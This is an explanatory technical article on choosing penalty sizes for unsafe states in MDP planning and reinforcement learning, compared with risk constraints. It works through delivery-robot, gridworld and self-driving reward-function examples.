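# Large penalties for unsafe states in planning: choosing the size, and when to use a constraint instead

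## What a penalty for unsafe states is and why planners use one

A penalty for unsafe states is a fixed number subtracted from a planner's objective each time the plan enters a state the designer has declared off limits. A planner is any program that works out what a machine should do, either by searching a known model of the world or by trial and error in a simulator, as in reinforcement learning. If a finished delivery is worth 100 points and hitting a pedestrian subtracts 1,000, the program needs no separate rule about pedestrians. It looks for the plan with the highest average total, and plans that hit people tend to have low totals, though how reliably they do depends on the size of the penalty.

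Designers often choose the size of the penalty without much theory. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe penalising failures as common practice in reinforcement learning, with the penalty's size as a heuristic. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, call the usual penalties arbitrary and say that too small a penalty leaves a policy that still reaches unsafe states, while too large a penalty slows learning.

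The alternative is to set a condition, for instance that at most one trip in a hundred may end in a collision, and look for the best plan that meets it.

### The planning problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (for example, the robot's position and battery level), a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a task reward r(s, a), which is the reward for doing the task before any safety penalty. Work on motion planning and control usually uses the negative of the reward, called a cost. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two conventions as equivalent.

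A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It is more than a route, because it also covers what to do when a corridor turns out to be blocked. Following a policy produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which is simplest for tasks that are sure to end. The return is random because the transitions are random, so the planner maximises its average, the expected return J(π).

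### The same requirement as a penalty and as a constraint

The designer marks some states as unsafe. C(π) is the expected number of times that policy π enters an unsafe state, discounted in the same way as the rewards. If the first entry ends the run and γ = 1, C(π) is the failure probability.

| | Penalised problem | Constrained problem |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | maximise J(π) − P · C(π) over all policies | maximise J(π) over the policies with C(π) ≤ d |
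| In words | earn as much as possible, paying P for every entry into an unsafe state | earn as much as possible without exceeding the risk limit |
| What the designer sets | P, in units of task reward | d, a probability or an expected number of violations |

Poupart's *Lecture 10* (2025) gives a typical constrained problem from driving, which is to minimise the arrival time while keeping the probability of collision at or below β. Massiani and colleagues study the strictest case, d = 0, in which the machine must never fail.

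The word "penalty" has a second use that can cause confusion. One version of the penalised problem in Poupart's lecture penalises only the amount by which the failure rate exceeds the limit. With a limit of 1%, a policy that fails 0.9% of the time would receive no penalty, while one that fails 3% of the time would be penalised for two percentage points. Computing this penalty requires knowing the failure rate of the whole policy. The flat penalty P can be applied without knowing that rate because it attaches to individual states, which accounts for much of its appeal.

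As a small example, a delivery robot has four choices. A trip fails and ends if the robot enters an unsafe state, and there is no discounting. The rewards are averages over all trips, including failed ones, before any penalty.

| Choice | Expected task reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 100 | 10% |
| Middle route | 92 | 1% |
| Long route | 90 | 0.1% |
| Staying put | 0 | 0% |

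The 1% risk limit rules out the short route. Of the three remaining choices, the middle route has the highest reward, so it solves the constrained problem. Choosing randomly between routes does not improve on it. The best mix of the short and long routes within the limit takes the short route about one time in eleven and has an average reward of roughly 90.9.

In the penalised problem each choice scores its task reward minus P times its failure probability, and the winner depends on P.

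### Why the penalty is tempting

The simplest reason to use a penalty is that existing software runs unchanged. A planner already takes a reward function as input, and the penalty is one more term in it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning, but they concede that such penalties give a single objective that ordinary training code can minimise, require little of the problem beyond differentiability, and add little computation to each training step. Apart from the point about differentiability, much the same is true of planning.

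Dynamic programming also carries over. This is the family of methods that computes the value of a state, meaning the best expected return from there onwards, out of the values of the states that can follow it. With u(s′) equal to 1 if s′ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the penalised version reads:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − P · u(s′)] }

V(s′) contains all the information about the future that the planner needs. This is no longer true under a limit on total risk, because whether the robot may take a 0.5% risk in one corridor depends on how much risk the policy takes in the others. Massiani and colleagues note that value functions are only marginally useful for analysing constrained MDPs in general.

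A constraint can also change the form of the best policy. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy, one that takes a fixed action in each state, that is best from every starting state. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which both properties fail once there is a constraint. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives no reward, or move right, which gives +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. In the right state, it can only stay, which gives +1 on both. Only rewards from the first step count, and the second reward must average at least zero.

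Suppose the machine starts on the left three times out of four. Always moving breaks the constraint, and never moving earns 0.25. Moving with probability one third meets the constraint exactly and earns 0.5. If the machine starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best probability of moving rises to two thirds.

Engineers may not want a randomised policy because, as Szepesvári remarks, randomised decisions raise questions of accountability and explainability, for example in autonomous driving. Requiring a deterministic policy is also difficult, since even checking whether one exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every large instance). The penalised problem avoids both difficulties because it is still an ordinary MDP.

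With a penalty, the designer also has just one number to set. Nangue Tasse and colleagues complain that constrained methods require a separate cost signal and a new learning objective on top of the reward. But that one number can be hard to choose. Ramirez and colleagues object that a penalty coefficient fixes a rate of exchange between performance and the requirement, whereas a constraint specifies the level to reach. A building manager can check a 1% failure rate against the robot's log. P = 500 means only that one failure weighs as much as five average trips by the short route, and the designer has to solve the planning problem to find out how often the robot will fail.

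The last attraction of a penalty is more philosophical. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Anyone who accepts it will see a separate safety constraint as a sign of a badly written reward, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to the hypothesis this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more sceptical and calls the hypothesis a dogma, on the ground that a single reward leaves no room for goods that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

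*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under its reading of the hypothesis, a single reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal obey five axioms. Four come from classical expected-utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. Constrained goals can violate two of the five, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some chance mixture of the better and the worse is equally good. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A after both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome C.

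The robot example shows how independence fails under the 1% limit. The middle route beats the short one there because the short one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot stays in its dock on nine days out of ten, so the choice of route matters only on the tenth. Averaged over all days, the short route fails 1% of the time and earns 10, while the middle route fails 0.1% of the time and earns 9.2. Both routes are now within the limit, so the short route is preferred because it earns more.

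In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express every goal in a wider class that includes constrained MDPs. So a designer who really means the constraint has already given up the view that a single reward can express every goal. A penalty may still be useful, because these results concern whole systems of preferences or whole classes of problems, while the designer of one robot needs only a reward whose best plan is the right one for that robot.

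### How a safety penalty differs from reward shaping

People often call such a penalty "shaping", and Massiani and colleagues describe it as essentially a form of reward shaping. The term usually has a narrower meaning, which is adding extra rewards to the true reward to guide the learner toward good behaviour and speed up learning. For example, a robot that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal has little to learn from on the way, so small rewards for progress help. The designer still judges the finished policy by the true reward alone.

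Hints can produce the wrong behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells the standard example, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward for progress over and over.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the cure in 1999. In Bahrpeyma's restatement, the extra reward for a move from s to s′ must have the form

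F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns a fixed number to every state, a bit like height on a map. Over two steps the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel however long the path is. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero as the path grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy from a given start, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best, and riding in circles gains nothing. For tasks that end, setting Φ to zero in every final state gives the same result. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If nothing is known about the environment, this is the only form of extra reward based on transitions that is guaranteed not to change the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant.

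A safety penalty in this form would cancel out. Suppose Φ is −P in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. Entering an unsafe state then subtracts γP from the reward. Leaving it on the next step adds P, which is worth γP after one step of discounting, so the two cancel. A robot that stays there forever instead receives (1 − γ)P on every step, and the discounted total is also γP. If the unsafe state ends the run, Φ has to be zero there, so there is no penalty at all.

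Leaving the best policy unchanged is the desired result for a hint, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety penalty, which the designer adds to change that policy. On task reward alone, the delivery robot's best choice is the short route, which has a 10% failure rate. The penalty has to make a different choice better.

The term "safe" reward shaping is also easy to misread. Knox and colleagues point out that in this literature it means shaping that is guaranteed not to harm learning, which has nothing to do with harm to people. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 of them shaped the reward, for example by adding a reward for keeping near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically, so a hint that was supposed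 to leave the plan unchanged ends up changing it.

A safety penalty is supposed to change the plan, so the right test is whether the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one, not whether the best policies stay the same. What must be true of the task, the risk limit and P for the two solutions to match? Massiani and colleagues ask this for a machine that must never fail. In the delivery robot example, it arises with a risk limit of 1%.

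## Deciding what counts as unsafe and where to charge the penalty

Whether a penalty gives the same plan as a constraint depends on which constraint is meant. "Do not hit people" could mean that the robot must never hit anyone, that at most one trip in a hundred may include a collision, or that collisions must stay below some average number per trip. The same robot can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another. Poupart's lecture sorts constraints in roughly this way, into deterministic, probabilistic and expected ones.

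### Never, rarely, or few on average

Take two robots that sometimes enter a forbidden area.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with any violation | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Violations on such a trip | 50 | 1 |
| Failure probability | 1% | 50% |
| Expected violations per trip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A 1% limit on the failure probability allows robot A but not robot B. A limit of 0.5 on the expected number of violations allows both, and a rule that violations must never happen allows neither. If each violation is a scraped wall that costs the same to repair, the expected number is the natural measure. If a single violation would shut the service down, the failure probability matters more.

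If every violation incurs a penalty P, the expected total penalty is P times the expected number of violations. Both robots lose 0.5P on average, so no value of P makes the planner prefer A to B. To penalise the probability of failure instead, the designer has to charge only for the first violation of each trip. This happens automatically if the trip ends at that violation. Otherwise, the state must also record whether a violation has already occurred, because the planner uses only the current state. Adding this record doubles the number of states.

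Counting violations also treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues remark that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby, and suggest smaller penalties for milder violations. In a constrained problem, the designer can make the same distinction by assigning milder violations a lower cost and limiting the expected total cost.

Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, object that a limit on an average may restrict individual outcomes very little. They instead require the total reward to stay above a floor in every possible outcome, and show that this is equivalent to giving any total at or below the floor a value of minus infinity. As they also point out, this infinite penalty gives all policies that can break the floor the same value, even if some are much worse than others. If no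 policy can guarantee the floor, the planner has no basis for preferring a policy that breaks it 0.1% of the time to one that breaks it half the time.

So requiring that a policy never enter an unsafe state works only if some policy can meet that requirement. With random disturbances, there may be no such policy, and Massiani and colleagues then recommend limiting the risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure from every state. They consider only policies that are certain to finish, which rules out staying put. Of the delivery robot's three routes, only the long one, with a 0.1% chance of failure, would be safe by this definition, although the middle route is within the 1% limit and earns more.

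The designer also has to say whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole run, a distinction Poupart makes. A limit of 0.1% per step allows a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps, if the chances are independent. Discounting can loosen a limit on the whole run. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as only 0.049 violations, so a policy that is certain to fail at that step still satisfies a limit of 0.05.

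### Charging once, at every step, or at the end of the run

Suppose a robot earns one point per step in a 100-step run. It spends 40 steps on the pavement, then 10 in a cycle lane the designer has marked as unsafe, then 50 on the pavement again. With a penalty of P = 20 and no discounting, the robot's total depends on how the penalty is applied.

| Charging rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
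| Once, on entry | 100 − 20 | 80 |
| At every step in the lane | 100 − 10 × 20 | −100 |
| On entry, which also ends the run | 40 − 20 | 20 |

A one-off charge on entry gives the robot no reason to leave the lane once it is there. The penalty is the same for ten steps in the lane as for one, and two quick crossings incur twice the penalty of one long stay. This is reasonable if entry itself does the harm, as when a robot contaminates a clean room. If the harm grows with time, as when a car drives on the wrong side of the road, a charge at every step is a better match. But the designer then has to adjust P whenever the step length changes, because a robot that decides twice as often incurs twice the total penalty for the same ten seconds in the lane.

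The term P · u(s′) in the dynamic-programming equation is a per-step penalty. It subtracts P for every move that ends in an unsafe state, including moves that began in one. To penalize entry alone, the program should subtract P only when s is safe and s′ is unsafe.

Ending the run when the robot enters an unsafe state effectively increases the penalty. In the example, the robot loses the 20 points and also the 60 points it would have earned in the remaining steps, so entering the lane lowers its total by 80. A designer can therefore use a smaller P, as long as the rest of the run would have earned positive reward. Massiani and colleagues note that the penalty has to be larger if the run continues after a failure, because the machine can go on collecting reward.

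Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, combine a per-step charge with an ending. In their model, a machine that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and loses C at every step, which comes to

C + γC + γ²C + … = C / (1 − γ)

Their program uses −C/(1 − γ) as the value of the unsafe state instead of simulating an endless stay there. With γ = 0.99, as in all their experiments, C = 1 is equivalent to a one-off penalty of 100. Massiani and colleagues apply the penalty once and then move the machine to a state where nothing more happens. Anyone who copies a penalty from one set-up to the other without converting it will be off by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

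### When crashing early pays

If each remaining step subtracts from the return, ending the run early avoids those losses. Suppose each step subtracts c, for energy or lost time, and N steps remain. Finishing loses cN and crashing now loses P, so crashing is better whenever P is less than cN. With 60 steps left and c = 1, a penalty of 50 makes crashing better by 10 points. A reward G for finishing reduces the problem, since crashing is then better only if P is less than cN − G.

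Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a "chain-walk" of four states. The machine starts in s₀ and should reach the goal s₃ without entering the unsafe state s₁. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the run ends at s₁ or s₃. In the version without randomness, one action leads directly to s₁, while the other leads to s₂ and from there to s₃. If entering s₁ gives the same reward as any other move, the unsafe route totals −1 and the safe route −2, so the best policy always enters the unsafe state. It goes to the goal only if the reward for entering s₁ is below −2.

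That figure includes the step cost, because the penalty in this example replaces the usual reward. If the program instead subtracts P in addition to the step cost, any P above 1 is enough. Randomness can raise the requirement. If the move from s₂ to s₃ fails one time in four and must be retried, the safe route takes 1 + 1/0.75 ≈ 2.33 steps on average, so the total cost of entering s₁ must be more than 2.33.

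Learning programs do find this loophole. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent on a grid with a lava square, where reaching the goal added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.1. When the lava penalty was small, the agent learned unsafe policies that ended its runs early.

A better-known example is the 4-by-3 grid in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The right-hand column has two exits, worth +1 in the top corner and −1 just below it, and a wall blocks one square in the middle. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. All other squares have the same reward, and there is no discounting. The −1 exit works like an unsafe state that ends the run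 and carries a penalty of 1.

With the penalty fixed, the best policy changes as the reward per step varies. The table omits some ranges because the chapter leaves them as an exercise.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to the +1 exit and accept the risk of slipping into the −1 exit |
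| −0.04 | Take the long way round rather than the shortcut past the −1 exit, though a small risk remains |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means walking into a wall repeatedly |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, shows the action these policies take in each square of the same grid, drawn upside down. In the harshest case, the agent heads from the start towards the −1 exit, which is four moves away, rather than the +1 exit, which is five. Without slips, this would save one step and give up two points, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty per step exceeded 2, but slips lower that threshold.

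The published boundary of −1.6284 is close but not exact. Solving the equations for this grid shows that the route from the start switches to the −1 exit at a step cost of about 1.56. From the square beside that exit, the switch comes at about 1.65. This may explain why Gao's drawing for the harshest case still shows the agent heading for the +1 exit from that square.

The bottom row of the table shows the risk of one possible fix, rewarding the machine for every step it survives. Standard simulated walking robots have this "alive bonus", which Thomas and colleagues removed from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already contain the safety objective. The bonus is harmless for a robot that only has to keep walking, but without discounting, a delivery robot whose bonus exceeds its step cost would do best by never delivering anything.

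Thomas and colleagues' model removes the incentive to crash early by charging a penalty C at every step after a crash, forever. If C is greater than c, the penalty for each step of driving, then crashing now cannot give a lower total penalty than driving on, no matter how many steps remain. A constraint leaves the incentive in place but limits how often the machine can act on it. Under a 1% limit, if c is large enough, the best policy may use the full 1% on deliberate early crashes.

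### States from which failure is already certain

A collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead and the car cannot swerve, it will hit them about 0.92 seconds later even under full braking.

Thomas and colleagues use a similar car to explain what they call an irrecoverable state. Such a state is still safe, but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to an unsafe one. Massiani and colleagues work with the opposite set, the viability kernel, which contains every state from which the machine can still avoid failure forever. Both definitions assume that actions have predictable results. When results are random, some states fall in between, and even the best policy fails from them, say, 30% of the time.

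Designers usually mark only the collision as unsafe. Thomas and colleagues require only this, since working out which states are irrecoverable takes knowledge of how the machine moves. They do assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. For the car, the time it needs to stop sets this number, and a planner with an accurate model that looks that far ahead can tell when it has to brake. Planners for other machines must look much further ahead. If the unsafe state is "stranded with a flat battery", a robot without enough charge to get home may drive around for another hour before reaching that state.

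The delay also weakens the penalty because of discounting. If the car makes 50 decisions per second, the collision comes 46 steps after the state in which it became unavoidable. With γ = 0.95, the penalty has only about 9% of its full weight in that earlier state (0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 0.094). The designer would have to set P at more than 1,000 to match an immediate penalty of 100. The car may also still be collecting task reward during those 46 steps.

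In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot that drives off the edge of a shelf falls for a while and then breaks on the floor. Its badly designed reward is −1 per unit of time on most of the shelf, 0 at the far end and +1 while falling. With their default settings and a fall lasting one unit of time, the penalty for breaking has to exceed about 4.4 to keep the robot on the shelf. If the fall lasts three units, their formula gives about 39. Applying the penalty when the robot crosses the edge lowers these thresholds, by the same calculation, to about 1.6 for the short fall and 1.9 for the long one.

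They advise penalising the earlier failure when one failure leads to another. For the car, the designer could mark as unsafe any state in which the pedestrian is closer than the braking distance. This requires a good estimate of that distance. On a wet road where the car slows only half as quickly, the braking distance is 50 metres, so a rule based on 25 metres would apply the penalty too late. A rule that always assumes a wet road would keep the car away from places where it could drive safely in dry weather.

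The collision itself should still carry a penalty. Without one, the planner has no incentive to brake once the car has been penalised for getting too close. In the example above, full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 to about 12.6 metres per second, which could make the pedestrian's injuries much less severe. A penalty that increases with impact speed preserves the incentive to brake.

### Dangers missing from the unsafe set

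If the designer's list of unsafe states includes collisions with pedestrians but not with cyclists, the robot receives no penalty for hitting a cyclist and loses only any task reward it misses as a result. Raising the penalty P does not help, because the program does not apply it to these collisions.

A constraint on the same list has the same gap, because C(π) counts only entries into the listed states. A robot that hits a cyclist every day but never touches a pedestrian has C(π) = 0 and meets even the strictest limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues make the related point that the cost function for a constrained method can be as hard to specify as a reward.

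When a robot learns from collisions it detects itself, its sensors can also leave gaps in the record. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors of equal length, one bright and one dark. In the bright corridor it bumps into someone on 1% of trips, and its camera records every collision. In the dark corridor it does so on 2% of trips, but the camera records only one collision in five. The recorded rates are then 1% and 0.4%, so a planner that relies on them will choose the dark corridor, where the true risk is twice as high.

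A larger penalty makes this worse. The dark corridor appears to be 0.6 points better with P = 100 and 6 points better with P = 1,000, so the robot would accept a longer detour to use it. A constraint fails in the same way, because a 0.5% limit on recorded collisions rules out the bright corridor and allows the dark one.

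## How the size of the penalty changes the plan

Once the designer has marked the unsafe states and decided how to apply the penalty, the size of the penalty, P, determines how much task reward the planner will give up to avoid a failure. With P = 150, each extra percentage point of failure probability lowers a plan's score by 1.5 points, so the planner accepts the extra risk only if it adds more than 1.5 points of task reward.

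### The switching points of the delivery robot

The delivery robot can take the short route (average reward 100, failure probability 10%), the middle route (92 and 1%) or the long route (90 and 0.1%), or it can stay put (0 and 0%). Subtracting P times the failure probability gives these scores:

| P | Short route | Middle route | Long route | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 91.5 | 89.95 | 0 | Short |
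| 150 | 85 | 90.5 | 89.85 | 0 | Middle |
| 1,000 | 0 | 82 | 89 | 0 | Long |
| 100,000 | −9,900 | −908 | −10 | 0 | Staying put |

Two choices tie when the penalty P equals the reward given up by taking the safer one divided by the failure probability avoided. Above that value, the safer choice scores higher.

| Change of plan | Reward given up | Failure probability avoided | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
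| Short to middle | 8 | 0.09 | 88.9 |
| Middle to long | 2 | 0.009 | 222.2 |
| Long to staying put | 90 | 0.001 | 90,000 |

The best plan is the short route when the penalty P is below 88.9, the middle route between 88.9 and 222.2, the long route between 222.2 and 90,000, and staying put above 90,000. Any penalty between 88.9 and 222.2 gives the same plan as the 1% risk limit. The designer could multiply a penalty just above 222.2 by 400 without changing the plan.

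A larger penalty never makes an exact planner choose a riskier plan. Suppose plan A is best at penalty P and plan B is best at a larger penalty P′. Then

J(A) − P · C(A) ≥ J(B) − P · C(B)

J(B) − P′ · C(B) ≥ J(A) − P′ · C(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves (P′ − P)(C(A) − C(B)) ≥ 0, so B fails no more often than A. The first line then implies that B earns no more than A. As P rises, the failure probability falls in steps, and the planner gives up some reward at each step.

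Some learning methods give the policy a bonus for keeping its choice of action random, which makes the policy change gradually with P instead of in steps. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies such policies and concludes from its experiments that the penalty controls the probability of failure, while the weight on the bonus controls how well the policy handles extra noise in its actions.

Raising P can also achieve very little. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step the arm's tip spent inside a pillar. The learned paths passed 9.6 millimetres from the pillar surface on average. Raising the penalty 25-fold, to 5, widened the gap only to 9.9 millimetres. With a penalty of 10, the gap grew to 17.3 millimetres and the collision rate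 fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only 3 of the 10 training runs kept more than 20 millimetres away.

Hao explains that a collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so a path that misses by one millimetre scores no worse than one that misses by fifty. Adding a proximity penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar widened the gap to 47.9 millimetres, even though the collision penalty was still only 0.2. Hao also tested the arm with thicker pillars than those in training. At the largest size, the arm reached the goal without a collision 89.4% of the time with the proximity penalty and 18.0% of the time with the collision penalty of 10. Hao does not rule out that a larger collision penalty would have worked, but a designer who wants a safety margin can encourage one directly by penalising closeness.

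An exchange rate between risk and reward is sometimes closer to what people want than a fixed limit on risk. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, give the example of an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A low risk limit keeps the vehicle away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples lie beside them. A high limit lets it approach obstacles for samples that are worth only slightly more. They therefore let the risk limit rise with the expected reward, but by less and less, because a small gain on an already successful mission would not justify much more danger. A fixed penalty also lets the planner accept more risk for more reward, but the exchange rate stays constant. At P = 150, the tenth percentage point of risk lowers a plan's score by 1.5 points, the same as the first.

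### When the rewards or the routes change

The right value of P depends on the scale of the task reward. Suppose the company doubles all the rewards, so that the three routes earn 200, 184 and 180. The switching points double too, to 177.8, 444.4 and 180,000. With P = 150, the robot used to take the middle route, but now the short route scores higher, 185 to 182.5. The robot's failure rate rises from 1% to 10% with the same penalty. A 1% risk limit would still select the middle route, because doubling every reward leaves their order unchanged.

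The penalty needed also depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose the rewards are the original ones and building work closes the middle and long routes. At P = 150 the short route scores 85 and staying put scores 0, so the robot sets off and fails on one trip in ten. The 1% limit would keep it in its dock. A penalty would have to exceed 100/0.1 = 1,000 to have the same effect.

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) also complain that in self-driving research, a collision penalty set by hand is hard to interpret because its effect depends heavily on the size of the other rewards. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined, from a 2018 driving system called CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. Every tenth of a second, the car also earns points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour.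 At 60 km/h it earns 120 points in a fifth of a second, which is more than the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

Knowing which penalty works for one task is therefore little help in choosing one for the next. Ramirez and colleagues add that the effect of changing a coefficient is often nonlinear, and so hard to predict even within a single task. They say that having several requirements makes this worse, because the designer has to choose the coefficients jointly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) gives an example from learning systems in which a safeguard replaces unsafe actions and a penalty discourages the learner from proposing them. On a simulated pendulum, every penalty factor tested gave stable learning and fewer interventions by the safeguard. On a simulated quadrotor, only the higher factors did. On a navigation task with an obstacle always between the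 start and the goal, a low factor worked best.

### Penalties so large that the robot does nothing

As P grows, task reward counts for less. If there are finitely many plans, then above some value of P the planner minimises the failure probability and uses reward only to break ties. For the delivery robot, that value is 90,000. Above it, the robot gives up 90 points per trip to avoid one failure in a thousand trips. Staying put is the only option without risk, so the robot never delivers anything. The agent in Russell and Norvig's grid that repeatedly walked into a wall was doing much the same.

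A large enough penalty makes the robot do nothing only if doing nothing is the safest choice. If there were a 0.05% chance of someone tripping over the parked robot each time it stayed home, the last switching point would rise to 90/0.0005 = 180,000. If the chance were 0.2%, the long route would be both safer and more rewarding, and no penalty would keep the robot at home.

A learning program can also stop acting at a penalty well below the one at which inaction becomes the best plan. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes an experiment where a simulated robot had to press a button and the experimenters deliberately set the collision penalties much too high. Domino, a method that learns several different policies for one task, produced policies that never touched the button and had returns near zero. The paper's own method began its main training phase from behaviour that already earned a high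 reward. Under the same penalties, all its policies pressed the button and earned much more. Pressing the button was therefore still worthwhile, but Domino failed to find a better policy than inaction.

Some designers add a reward for moving, partly to discourage freezing. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small car-like robot to get out of dead ends and gives it a small reward at each step for its speed and rate of turning. The other rewards are much larger, at +500 for escaping, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. These sizes are meant to make safety clearly dominate, and the penalties do outweigh the rewards for moving. But the crash penalty is no larger than the reward for escaping. Ignoring the small terms, a robot that escapes on half its runs and crashes on the other half averages zero, the same as one that never moves.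 Setting off would therefore be worthwhile at any crash rate below 50%.

### How many crashes a reward function will accept

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a test for self-driving reward functions. They consider three trips. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the third, it never leaves its parking place. If G is the return of each trip, there may be a success probability p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

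G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash adds half a trip. The distance driven per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Under its reward function, a car should drive rather than stay parked only if it crashes less often than a break-even rate. Anyone can compare that rate, expressed in kilometres per collision, with that of human drivers.

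A 2018 reward function by Isele and others for crossing intersections gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a path of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, or 20 steps. A successful crossing therefore returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, and returns −1. Trying to cross has the same expected return as never moving when the probability of success, p, is 0.8349, or about five successful crossings per crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, that is 0.11 kilometres per collision.

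They chose ten publications for detailed study and could apply the test to nine, since a collision appeared impossible in the tenth. All the returns below are undiscounted and depend on their assumptions about speed and distance.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Never moving | Success | Km per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
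| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Jaritz, racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | None |
| Chen, roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Min, motorway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None |
| Wang, city driving (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | None |
| Toromanoff, city driving (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | None |
| Isele, intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
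| LeTS-Drive, crowds (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

Seven of the nine functions have no indifference point, because a trip certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked. In most of these, the car earns so much by driving half the distance that the collision penalty hardly changes its score. Wang's function gives the same result mainly because the parked car loses thousands of points for not moving at the desired speed. Jaritz's function comes from a video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

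LeTS-Drive, which drives through crowds, is the most cautious of the nine. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed and comes to about 2,326 points at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second. (The article prints −515.71 as the return for the crash, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and so does working back from the final result.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions, using the age groups with the most collisions per kilometre (16- and 17-year-olds) and the fewest (50- to 60-year-olds). They also made a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by assuming 37 times the usual risk for that age. Because American law allows sober teenagers to drive and forbids drunk ones, they take the two teenage figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts.

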